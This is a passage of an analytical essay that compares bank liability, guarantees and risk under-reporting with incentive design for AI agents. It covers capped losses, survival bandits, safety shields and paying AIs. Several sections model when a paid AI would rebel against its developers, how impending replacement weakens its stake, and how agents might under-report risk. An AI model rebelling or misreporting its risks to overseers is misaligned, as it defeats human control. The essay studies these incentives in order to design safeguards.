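This model suits an AI agent that can lose only the budget its developer gave it. Armstrong and Brigo's model suits an agent that can do damage far beyond its budget, but only if the agent can keep increasing its rewards by risking larger and rarer disasters. An agent that skips fire precautions in a warehouse doesn't meet that condition, because it saves at most the cost of the precautions, however bad the fire would be. A limit on expected shortfall could restrain that agent if the losses measured included the damage to everyone.

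### How much liability explains in real banks

Until the 1930s, most US bank shareholders faced double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. The rule had exceptions, which let economists compare bankers who had more to lose with those who had less.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. Bank presidents often owned a large part of their bank, with an average stake of 20% where records survive. Under common law, most of what a wife owned became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. From the 1840s, states passed laws that protected a wife's property, but only if the couple married after the law passed. Two presidents of the same age in the same state could therefore have different amounts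 at risk, for example if one had been widowed and had remarried after the law passed.

Banks whose presidents had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to renew bad loans to avoid admitting a loss, a practice called "evergreening". They lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was greatest for presidents whose wives came from richer families, as one would expect if the protected wealth was the cause. Government guarantees can't explain the difference, because there was no deposit insurance and the banks were too small to expect a rescue.

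Elijah Drew's case shows how the protection worked. Drew founded a Boston bank in 1872 and owned 451 of its 3,000 shares. His wife inherited $250,000 the following year, and because they had married in 1855, after the law changed, his creditors couldn't claim the money. Drew made risky loans and ignored a bank examiner's advice to stop paying dividends. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator sought $140,000 from Drew and recovered none of it.

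In Koudijs and colleagues' model, a risk-averse banker chooses between two projects with the same average return. If all his wealth is at risk, he chooses the safer one. If the law protects a large enough share of his household's wealth, he takes more deposits and chooses the riskier one, because if the bank fails, he keeps the protected wealth however badly the project went. A risk-averse AI agent whose losses are capped could reason in the same way.

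The evidence from the Great Depression covers many more banks. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different liability rules. It matched states within the same Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis differently. Distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency efforts to raise capital, was 29% higher among banks with ordinary limited liability. These banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, a common outcome for troubled banks at the time.

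For every 100 cases of distress under double liability, there would have been 129 under limited liability, so double liability would have prevented about 22% of the distress at limited-liability banks (29/129). That is only part of the effect of limited liability, because double liability still caps what shareholders can lose, and they often paid less than they owed. In the 1870s, the regulator of national banks collected only 41% of what it demanded from shareholders. Unlimited liability might have prevented more distress. The study also counts troubled banks rather than the size of their losses, so it can't show how much of the tail risk fell on other people.

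*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018), a study published by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found no such benefit before the Depression. It compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks had limited liability. Nationally regulated banks had double liability in both states, which helped separate the effect of the rule from local conditions. Between 1925 and 1929, double-liability banks held no more cash or capital relative to their assets than limited-liability banks. The estimates suggested that they held less, though the difference was not statistically significant.

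The proposed explanation is that double liability also protected depositors, who then had less reason to watch their bank and withdraw money at signs of trouble. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. Aldunate and colleagues also found larger outflows, but interpret them as a sign that these banks were in worse condition.

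The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate's group also found that limited-liability banks did not have less cash or more debt just before the Depression. They suspect that the extra risk was in the quality of the loans, which balance sheets don't show, or that the banks gambled after their first losses. The FDIC study's measures of risk would have missed both. But earlier research on double liability gave mixed results, and comparing two states or eight pairs of states can't rule out other differences between them as the explanation. Liability probably affects how much risk banks take, but it doesn't explain most bank failures.

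The effect may also depend on whose liability changes. Aldunate, in a summary also titled *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, conjectures that double liability worked mainly because bank managers and directors of the time owned large stakes in their banks. If so, the incentive depends on the decision-maker's own exposure to losses. For an AI agent, that would be the agent's exposure, regardless of what its developer might owe.

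### Shutdown as a floor under losses

An AI agent's losses can be capped, as they are under limited liability. Forethought, for example, assigns a payoff of $0 to an AI whose rebellion fails. Wages give the AI more to lose, much as shares do for a banker, but it still can't lose more than its wages and whatever else it has.

CARA doesn't remove this floor. At α = 0.01, a CARA agent prefers the certain payoff S to the gamble T, which has a 0.5% chance of losing 100, but it switches to T when its own loss is capped at 5. The expected utility of S is 0.00995. Without the cap, the expected utility of T is 0.995 × (1 − e^(−0.012)) + 0.005 × (1 − e^1) ≈ 0.0033. With the cap, the last term becomes 0.005 × (1 − e^(0.05)), which raises T's expected utility to about 0.0116.

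The agent would still choose T if the cap were doubled to 10. It returns to S only if it bears at least 32.5 of the loss of 100. The threshold for a risk-neutral agent is 38.8, so risk aversion at this level makes only a modest difference. Even a cap of 32.5 would not keep the agent on S if the disaster became rarer and larger. Suppose that T instead loses 1,000 with probability 0.0005, which is the same loss on average. A fully liable CARA agent would find this far worse than the original gamble, but the agent with the cap of 32.5 would accept it, because its own loss is no larger than before and a tenth as likely.

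A bigger stake can make an agent refuse such gambles. Suppose a CARA agent expects wages worth w dollars and would forfeit them all if a disaster happened. Its utility without the gamble is 1 − e^(−αw). If q is the probability of disaster, the gamble's expected utility is at most 1 − q, however large the gain. The agent therefore refuses every gamble in which q is at least e^(−αw). At α = 0.01, wages worth about $530 make it refuse any gamble with a 0.5% chance of disaster, and wages worth $1,382 lower the threshold to one in a million. With $394 at stake, it would accept the 0.5% chance for an extra gain of about $29.

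These are small sums, and they are a point in favour of paying cautious agents. But the agent treats a disaster that costs others $1,000 the same as one that costs them $1 billion if it would lose the same wages in either case. Like a VaR limit, the stake restricts the probability of a disaster but not its size. The stake also has no effect if the agent expects that nobody will trace the harm back to it, or that the harm will appear only after it has spent its pay.

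A CARA agent with a floor also meets Armstrong and Brigo's definition of a trader who seeks risk in the tail, since any utility that can't fall below some level satisfies it. Calling an agent "risk-averse" because it has a CARA utility function can therefore mislead. Its dislike of losses grows exponentially if there is no floor, but an agent with a floor is indifferent to further losses once it reaches it.

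Shutdown limits an agent's losses only if the agent cares solely about its own future, such as the wages or rewards it will receive. Forethought's imaginary AI that dislikes red paperclips would still count it as a loss if someone made 2,000 of them after its shutdown. An agent that cares about human welfare in the same way has no limit on the harms it counts as losses, even though it can't compensate anyone for them.

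### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

The way a task ends can also cap an agent's losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, the agent also has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. If the budget is b and an action would bring a reward of R, the agent receives R or −b, whichever is greater. Its principal, the person it works for, may have to bear any loss beyond b.

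The paper's example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The table shows the average reward for each choice when the assistant has one round left and a budget of 10.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average with full losses | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
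| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer would serve the user best, but the assistant gives the very detailed one. It does this even though nobody designed it to like risk, because it maximizes its average reward and the cap removes most of the difference in reward between annoying the user and infuriating them.

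A heavier penalty does not help, because the assistant would still lose only 10 if the worst outcome scored −1,000,000 instead of −100. The principal could instead raise the reward for the safe action's outcome. In this example, that reward would have to exceed 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that changing rewards can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome if the agent has two actions that share no possible outcomes. They cannot guarantee this without such a pair.

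The cap has the opposite effect when the agent has many rounds left. The agent then loses all its future rewards if it runs out of budget, so an agent with a low budget becomes too cautious and keeps asking for more detail. In the example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large budget, it returns to the action with the best average reward. The danger of excessive risk-taking is greatest when an agent has little budget left and its task is nearly over, much as a bank close to failure has the most to gain from gambling.

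These results come from mathematics and simulated choices, and they assume an agent that knows every probability and plans perfectly. They also depend on how losses enter the agent's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer can give the last step a reward of −100 even though the task ends there. The very detailed answer would then average 4.5, so the assistant would choose the moderate one. A developer can remove this kind of cap by changing the score, provided someone can observe and quantify the harm.

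### Can training replace liability?

The law can change how much shareholders have to pay, up to what they own, but it can't make them care about what depositors lose. A developer, by contrast, can try to train an agent to take into account harms it will never have to compensate. If the training works, the agent chooses as though it were fully liable, even if it has no money.

The agent may not need to care about others as much as itself. Suppose the disaster in the original S-and-T example makes the CARA agent lose 5 and other people lose 95, and the agent counts each unit they lose as 0.29 of a unit of its own. It then acts as if it would lose 32.5 and picks S. If the disaster is ten times rarer and the total loss is 1,000, the same agent still picks S, because the loss it counts has grown to about 294. Capping the agent's own loss at 32.5 didn't prevent that gamble. Even modest concern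 for others can work better than a larger personal stake, because the loss the agent counts grows with the harm.

This is the best reason to doubt that the lesson from limited liability applies to AI agents. It is weaker as a defence of Forethought's proposal, because developers would rely on paying an AI mainly when they had failed to give it the right values. A misaligned AI that cares only about paperclips and its pay can lose only a limited amount, and its developers have to rely on the size of its stake.

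Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about resources would also shape its deeper values. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible on average, and knew that twice the money would buy twice the paperclips, would have no reason to be cautious with money. Training it to be cautious would therefore probably change how it valued paperclips. But it could become cautious about paperclips without coming to care about anyone else. Success in training an AI to be cautious about resources therefore doesn't imply success in training it to care about other people's losses, and either trait might not last at high stakes.

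Developers can test for a cap by running a simulated task in which the agent's own payoffs stay the same while the damage to other people rises from $1,000 to $1 million. If the agent takes the same gamble at every level of damage, its concern for others is either absent or too weak to affect the choice. The test is informative only if the agent knows about the damage and doesn't behave differently because it suspects a simulation.

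## Do AI agents have anything like bailouts?

Developers protect AI agents from the results of their mistakes in several ways, but these protections resemble bailouts only if they also reduce the agent's own penalty for failing. Even for banks, economists disagree about what an expected rescue does. It can make a bank reckless because failure costs less, or careful because the bank becomes more valuable and its owners have more to lose.

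### How an expected rescue can work both ways

Franchise value is the worth of a bank's future profits, which it loses if it fails. The bank in the earlier example owes $95 and can make either a safe loan, which leaves it with $100, or a riskier one, which leaves it with $120 or $70 with equal probability. If its franchise value is V dollars, the shareholders have 5 + V with the safe loan. With the riskier loan, they have 25 + V half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 12.5 + V/2. They do better with the riskier loan if V is below 15.

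This assumes that creditors charge the same however much risk the bank takes. Creditors who noticed the gamble would demand $120 in the good case to make up for receiving only $70 in the bad one, and the gamble would then earn the shareholders nothing. Economists call this pressure market discipline. A government guarantee on the bank's debts removes it, because the creditors get their money back either way. The result is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the losses.

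| Situation | Safe loan | Riskier loan | Shareholders gamble if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, alert creditors | 5 + V | 0.5V | never |
| Guaranteed debts, or inattentive creditors | 5 + V | 12.5 + 0.5V | V is below $15 |
| Guaranteed debts, and an 80% chance that the government keeps a failed bank open under the same owners | 5 + V | 12.5 + 0.9V | V is below $75 |

A guarantee also lets the bank borrow more cheaply, which raises its future profits. If this increases V, the value of those profits, from $10 to $20, the shareholders of a bank with guaranteed debts prefer the safe loan. A guarantee can therefore make a bank safer if its creditors were not monitoring its risk anyway. But if the rescue would save the owners as well as the creditors, V must be much larger for the owners to prefer the safe loan.

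### What German banks did when they lost their guarantees

German governments once guaranteed the debts of savings banks and Landesbanken, and had to give them enough capital to stay in business. Savings banks are small local lenders, while Landesbanken are large regional banks that lend to bigger companies and raise money by selling bonds. Private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantees were illegal state aid, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end them. New debt could still carry the guarantee until July 2005 if it matured by the end of 2015. No banking crisis prompted the change, so economists could study its effects without having to separate them from those of a crisis.

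The savings banks seem to have become more careful. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They gave each customer a Z-score, which combines five accounting ratios and is higher for safer borrowers. Allowing for local and economic conditions, the average score was 7.5% higher after the change, and the average loan was 17.2% smaller. The banks had cut off their riskiest borrowers and charged the rest 0.46 percentage points more interest.

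Scores rose by 0.29 at the banks whose customers had been riskiest and by 0.08 at the others. We would expect this if the guarantee had encouraged risk, though some of the riskiest banks might have drifted back towards the average anyway. Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks, using a logarithmic measure of each bank's distance from insolvency. The savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68, while the others fell from 4.26 to 3.62. More than half of the relative improvement came from the other banks getting worse, during a period that included a recession.

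*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found the reverse at the Landesbanken. The study covered 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all of them shared among several banks. The Z-scores of Landesbank borrowers, measured relative to the average German company, fell from −0.10 before July 2001 to −0.63 afterwards, while those of other banks' borrowers stayed at −0.24. The Landesbanken did not charge for the extra risk, and their interest rates fell by between 0.27 and 0.66 percentage points relative to those of other lenders.

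The banks that expected to lose the most franchise value took the most risk. Fischer and colleagues estimated each bank's expected loss from how far its credit rating fell once the guarantee ended in 2005. At the four Landesbanken whose ratings fell by four or more notches, borrowers' Z-scores dropped by 0.39 more than at the rest.

The four-year transition may have made things worse. From July 2001 the Landesbanken knew that their future profits would shrink, but they could still sell guaranteed bonds, so their creditors had no new reason to watch them. They sold many more bonds than before, especially the banks that expected to lose the most. This makes it harder to attribute their risk-taking to the loss of future profits, because a bank with a lot of cheap money to invest may lend carelessly whatever its franchise is worth. They also took risks beyond ordinary lending. Seven Landesbanken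 sponsored an average of 7% of the world's asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt that often funded mortgage securities. The market for it collapsed in 2007.

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the savings banks took more risk too. In their account, the Landesbanken passed their higher borrowing costs on to the savings banks, whose franchise value then fell. Gropp's group reported on the economics site VoxEU that savings banks tied to riskier Landesbanken had cut their risk by more than the others, which is hard to reconcile with Körner and Schnabel's finding.

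The savings banks got about 60% of their funding from customers' deposits, which deposit insurance still covered after the guarantee ended. Few of their creditors therefore had a new reason to monitor them, which supports Körner and Schnabel's view. But one would not expect banks seeking risk to make smaller loans at higher interest rates to safer customers, so the evidence on savings banks remains unsettled. The Landesbanken are better evidence that a bank may gamble when it expects to lose its franchise but can still borrow on the same terms.

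### How US banks failed without deposit insurance

Banks took ruinous risks long before governments routinely rescued them. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) assembled the accounts of about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024. Of these, 5,120 failed, more than half of them before 1935. Federal deposit insurance began only in 1934. Of the national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934, 19% failed.

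Failing banks looked much the same before and after deposit insurance was introduced. They typically grew fast, made loans that went bad, and came to rely on expensive borrowing as their profits fell. In both periods, a bank that ranked among the worst 5% on both solvency and reliance on expensive funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years. The average bank's chance was 2.5% in the earlier period and 1% in the later one.

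Before the 1930s, depositors often rushed to withdraw their money, but the banks that these runs brought down were mostly insolvent already. Government examiners blamed runs for fewer than 2% of the failures they classified, and attributed most of the rest to economic conditions, loan losses or fraud. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same economists, found that strong banks usually survived runs, for instance by borrowing from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. When a bank failed in this period, its depositors got back an average of only 66% of what it owed them.

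A bank can therefore leave others with its losses even when no one expects a bailout. Removing the guarantee also doesn't ensure market discipline. Uninsured depositors had good reason to watch their banks, but Correia and colleagues conclude that they were slow to react even when published accounts showed trouble years in advance.

Guarantees may still be harmful. Failing banks have grown faster before collapse in the modern period than they did earlier, and insured deposits now flow into them during their last five years, which may keep them open longer. But regulation and banking also changed over those 160 years, so comparing the two eras can't isolate the effect of insurance. The historical record is a reason not to treat the absence of a rescuer as evidence that an AI agent is safe.

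### Resets and human intervention

A reset in training looks like a bailout. Training in reinforcement learning usually consists of episodes. Each episode ends after a limited number of steps or when some condition is met, and the system then starts again from a new point (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, *Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024). A simulated drone that crashes is intact again when the next episode begins.

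When a simulated drone crashes, the simulator resets it and starts a new episode. The drone would have had a new episode anyway, whereas a bank's rescuers pay because the bank has failed. The reset also doesn't restore lost points. Suppose the drone earns one point for each of 100 steps and a crash ends the episode. If it crashes after 40 steps, it misses 60 points and never gets them back. The reset would be more like a bailout if the simulator repaired the drone at once and let it keep earning points in the same episode, so that it lost almost no points by crashing.

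Resetting a simulation after each episode can still hide how serious lasting harm is. A chemical leak that would poison a river for decades disappears when the episode ends, so the developer has to include a penalty for it in the score.

Human intervention comes closer to a bailout. If a person takes over a robot just before it hits a wall, the robot avoids the penalty for the collision. Unless the developer deducts points for the intervention, the robot may learn that driving towards walls carries little penalty.

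*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that can reverse an AI agent's mistakes. It considers tasks shared by several agents, where the system can undo the effects of a failed step by taking another. For example, if an agent books the wrong hotel, the system cancels the booking. Because mistakes are easy to reverse, the agent can guess more often with little consequence. The paper proposes lowering an agent's trust score whenever the system has to undo its work, much as airlines record near-misses.

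This analogy with insurance and road safety holds only if undoing a mistake also spares the agent a penalty. A developer who scores only the final result, after any cancellation, rewards the agent for guessing, but can avoid this by deducting points for every cancellation. Likewise, a lower trust score will change an agent's behaviour only if the agent cares about the score or developers use it in training.

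### Do agents trained with a safety filter behave worse without it?

A safety filter, or "shield", checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or corrects the dangerous ones. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested how training with a shield affects an agent's own behaviour. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield calculated the chance that each move would lead to a safety violation within the next few steps, and blocked moves that were too risky. Some agents trained without a shield, some with a shield that only blocked moves, and some with a shield that also gave them a negative reward for each blocked move.

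In most of the experiments, agents trained with a shield learned to behave less safely than agents trained without one, even when blocked moves brought a negative reward. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield probably needs to keep it after training.

Their explanation for the shield that only blocked moves is that the agent never experiences the bad results of unsafe moves, so it can't learn to avoid them. That is inexperience, not moral hazard. A bank that counts on a rescue knows the danger and may change its behavior as soon as it hears that the rescue is off, whereas an inexperienced agent would carry on until it had learned better. To detect moral hazard, an experimenter would have to tell an agent that already understood the danger whether the filter was on, and see whether it took more risks when it was. The Snake experiments compared ways of training,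 so they did not measure this effect. Results from Snake also can't establish how agents built on language models would respond.

Training with a filter, or "shield", can also help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. They still performed better than agents that had never had a shield, because it had helped them reach rewards that were otherwise hard to find. Phasing the shield out worked even better than switching it off all at once. Some safety violations remained, but considerably fewer than among the agents that had never had a shield.

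Developers can also penalize an agent for relying on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward an amount proportional to ‖u − u′‖², where u is the action the agent proposed and u′ is the action the filter allowed. An agent that learned perfectly under this rule would never propose an action the filter had to correct. In practice this is not guaranteed, and the result depends on the size of the penalty.

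Another answer is never to remove the filter, so that the agent's dependence on it matters only when the filter fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind, as long as the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, so that robots learn strategies that rarely trigger it.

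Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. A careful agent that makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 steps would cause an accident about once in 10 million steps. If training with the filter made the agent propose unsafe actions 100 times as often, it would cause an accident about once in 100,000 steps. That is still a tenth of the careful agent's accident rate without a filter. A filter can prevent a loss, whereas a bailout mostly moves it from creditors to taxpayers.

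This calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss any kind of danger. If its designers failed to foresee a particular hazard, the filter may miss every instance of it, and an agent that had become careless would then be more dangerous than one that had never had a filter. The ability to undo mistakes is a similarly incomplete protection. A government can repay depositors in full, but nobody can take back leaked medical records or revive someone a robot has killed. An agent that has learned to guess because most of its mistakes can be undone may also guess in the few cases where they can't.

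### When does having something to lose restrain an AI?

Forethought's proposal to pay AIs relies on the same incentive that franchise value gives banks, because an AI that rebels and fails loses its future pay. In one respect, wages are a better incentive than a bank guarantee, since they give the AI more to lose without reducing the penalty for failure.

The experience of the Landesbanken suggests that such an incentive can weaken as soon as a loss of future income is expected. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 and secure wages worth $800, or about 22 cents a day indefinitely, will rebel only if it is almost certain of success. If it learns that a newer model will replace it in a year and that its pay will then stop, its remaining wages are worth about $76, and it will rebel if it thinks its chance of success is above about 53%. Any savings it has would not change this threshold unless it would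 forfeit them too.

A developer could avoid this by holding back some of the pay until after the AI's retirement, on condition that it had behaved well. Forethought also suggests deferring payment, but because developers expect to be richer later. Deferral would matter most for less cautious AIs. With α = 0.000001, an AI that saw a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance of being paid would want about $3.94 million to cooperate, or roughly $1,000 a day. But deferred pay restrains an AI only if it trusts the promise, and an AI about to be replaced may have little reason to trust it.

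Franchise value is also likely to be lowest at the banks most tempted to gamble. Correia and colleagues cite estimates of 0% to 20% of a bank's assets, and expect the top of that range to be too high for failing banks, whose business is usually deteriorating. An AI that has already misbehaved and expects its developers to find out is in a similar position, because it may assume its future pay is already lost. Forethought also proposes paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. If developers kept paying an AI after it confessed, it would still have something to lose.

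Who would bear the loss also matters. Fischer and colleagues assume that a Landesbank's manager cares about the bank's future profits, even though those profits belong to its public owners. Paying an AI directly avoids that assumption, but developers often run many copies of the same AI, and one copy may not care what another receives. Forethought therefore recommends paying each copy.

Finally, a stake is a weaker deterrent when failure is less likely. In the $95 debt example, the riskier loan carries a 50% chance that the shareholders will lose their $15 franchise, which lowers the loan's expected value to them by $7.50. If the chance were one in 1,000, the reduction would be only 1.5 cents. Payments are therefore better suited to deterring a rebellion that may well fail than an action that almost always succeeds but very occasionally causes a disaster. A cautious AI would, however, give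 the rare loss more weight than a risk-neutral bank does.

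## Who plays the part of shareholders and regulators for an AI agent?

An AI agent's developer and users play the part of shareholders, because they choose what it should achieve and want it to perform well. The developer often plays the part of regulator too, by testing the agent and deciding what it may do. This arrangement is more likely to fail as banking did in 2008 if the agent gains from making its risks look small. But an honest agent can also understate its risks by mistake, and mistakes seem to explain part of the banking failure.

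### How a bank's owners, managers and regulators interact

Shareholders want a high return on the money they put in, and a bank can raise that return by holding less capital. If it earns $1 a year on assets of $100, its owners make 10% on capital of $10. On capital of $5 they make a little under 20%, because the bank pays interest on the extra $5 it borrows. Shareholders seldom run a large bank. They hire managers and pay them partly in shares and options, so that the managers gain and lose with the shareholders.

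Regulators, by contrast, demand more capital for more risk. Outsiders can't easily measure the risk of a large bank, so regulators start from the bank's own figures. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the rule for trading. The bank must hold capital equal to its ten-day VaR at the 1% level, multiplied by a number k that is normally 3. Regulators count the past year's "exceptions", days when the bank lost more than its reported VaR. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where k rises, and a bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where k is 4.

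This penalty is mild. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million, so an honest report would require $300 million of capital. If the bank reports $75 million, it needs only $225 million until it has enough exceptions to raise the multiplier, k. Even if k then rises to 4, the bank needs $300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. Closer scrutiny has other consequences for the bank, but the multiplier alone gives it little reason to tell the truth.

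### Did bankers see the crash of 2008 coming?

One popular explanation of the 2008 crisis is that bank executives took risks that were bad for their own shareholders. If so, banks should have done better when their chief executives had more of their own money in the bank's shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 large US banks by comparing each chief executive's shareholdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008.

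The average chief executive held shares and options worth $88 million, more than ten times a year's pay. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake, and so were more closely aligned with shareholders, did no better and may have done worse. After adjusting for size, past returns and other differences, a stake about five times as large was associated with a stock return about 10 percentage points lower. A simpler comparison of the quarter of banks with the largest stakes and the quarter with the smallest found no statistically significant difference in returns.

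More than three quarters of the executives also reported no share sales over the two years, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. Richard Fuld's stake in Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008, had been worth about $1 billion at the end of 2006. These figures exclude whatever the executives had cashed in before then, but they don't fit the idea that executives planned to get out before the crash.

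The result is weaker evidence about how well everyone else is protected. Because shareholders have limited liability, a manager who serves them faithfully may take more risk at the creditors' expense.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied people closer to the mortgages. They used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling loans into securities for investors. People who expected house prices to crash would presumably have sold a house or at least put off buying another. They compared the managers with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialize in property.

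From 2004 to 2006, the securitization managers bought more second homes and traded up to more expensive houses more often than the comparison groups did. They did not sell early, and their housing investments performed worse. Stock analysts at similar firms had bonuses too, so large bonuses may not explain the purchases. The managers also sold many of these homes in the bust, which suggests that they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

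Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had hedged, for example by betting against housing stocks. They also could not tell from the managers' own homes what the managers thought of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit.

Both studies count against the claim that bankers knew a crash was likely and close, but neither shows that they thought a crash impossible. Someone who saw a 2% chance of a crash each year might still keep their shares and buy a second home, because things would probably go well. The managers' eagerness to buy does suggest that they underestimated the risk. If so, part of the tail risk came from mistaken beliefs, which can arise without shareholders or bonuses.

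An AI agent can make the same mistake, and caution then protects it only weakly. In the earlier choice between a certain 1 (S) and a gain of 1.20 with a 0.5% chance of losing 100 (T), a CARA agent with α = 0.01 picks T if it wrongly puts the chance of the loss at 0.1%. An agent that ranks actions by expected shortfall at the 1% level is harder to mislead, and picks T only if it puts the chance below about 0.002%. But no attitude to risk helps an agent that hasn't considered the disaster at all.

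In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists add that firms may even prefer over-optimistic employees, because they cost less to motivate. A developer could favour over-optimistic agents without meaning to. Over 100 trial tasks, an agent that always picks T has a 61% chance of avoiding disaster. If it does, it scores 120, while an agent that always picks S scores 100.

### How banks shade the figures they report

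Banks' errors tend to be largest where a low figure saves them the most, so mistaken beliefs do not fully explain them. Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures from large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank with an accurate VaR at the 1% level should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however risky its trading is. The average was close to that, at 0.54, but it combines 0.09 before the crisis with 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

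When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. A bank with little capital has more reason to understate its risk because raising new capital is expensive. Such banks' risk figures also responded less to recent market swings, so they may have chosen to assume lower volatility. The link between low capital and exceptions was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

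To check whether these banks simply had worse models, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just over the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny that exceptions bring, so it has less to lose from further ones. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank with five exceptions may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, but it is hard to see why model quality would drop so sharply at that point.

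Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a similar pattern in lending. From 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital a loan required. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not others. When two banks lent to the same firm, both estimated the same probability, but sometimes only one could lower its capital requirement by underestimating it.

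Banks' estimates of default probability for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined capital. The gap between estimates and outcomes was widest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter of these loans, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

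Banks charged at least as much interest on the loans with the low estimates as on the others. This suggests that they knew about the risk, since a bank that believed its low estimates should have charged less. The study doesn't allege fraud. Banks mostly left the estimates on existing loans alone and were too optimistic about new ones, where errors would be harder for supervisors to spot.

### Does paying a cautious agent to be bold bring back shareholder pressure?

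Forethought suggests that developers could pay cautious AIs the way hedge funds pay their traders, so that the AIs act almost risk-neutrally with someone else's money. An agent under this arrangement would be paid somewhat like a bank manager.

Suppose a CARA agent receives pay P when its work earns its developer a profit of G. The developer can set

P = (1/α) × ln(1/(1 − βG)),

where β is a scale that keeps βG below 1. The agent's utility from its pay is then 1 − e^(−αP) = βG, which rises in a straight line with profit. The agent therefore ranks gambles by their average profit to the developer, as a risk-neutral agent would. This is a one-step version of a rule that Forethought derives for training, in which G is the training reward.

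The table shows the pay when α = 0.01 and β = 0.001 per dollar.

| Result for the developer | Agent's pay |
|---|---|
| Profit of $800 | $161 |
| Profit of $400 | $51 |
| Loss of $1,000 | fine of $69 |
| Loss of $50,000 | fine of $393 |
| Loss of $5 million | fine of $852 |

Pay more than triples when profit doubles, which cancels the agent's caution, so the agent is indifferent between a certain profit of $400 and a 50% chance of $800.

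The way a developer pays an agent can recreate some of the shareholders' pressure. If T instead yields 1.60, with the same 0.5% chance of losing 100, its average is 1.092, slightly better than the certain 1 from S. A CARA agent with its own money at stake would still pick S, but it picks T if the developer's pay makes it risk-neutral about profit. If the developer would bear only 5 of the loss and other people the remaining 95, T's average profit for the developer rises to 1.567, which gives the agent an even stronger reason to choose it.

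The agent may also be unable to pay its fines. An agent with $393 can pay the full fine for a loss of $50,000, but it would pay no more for a loss of $5 million. Beyond $50,000, it has the same incentive as a shareholder whose bank is already insolvent.

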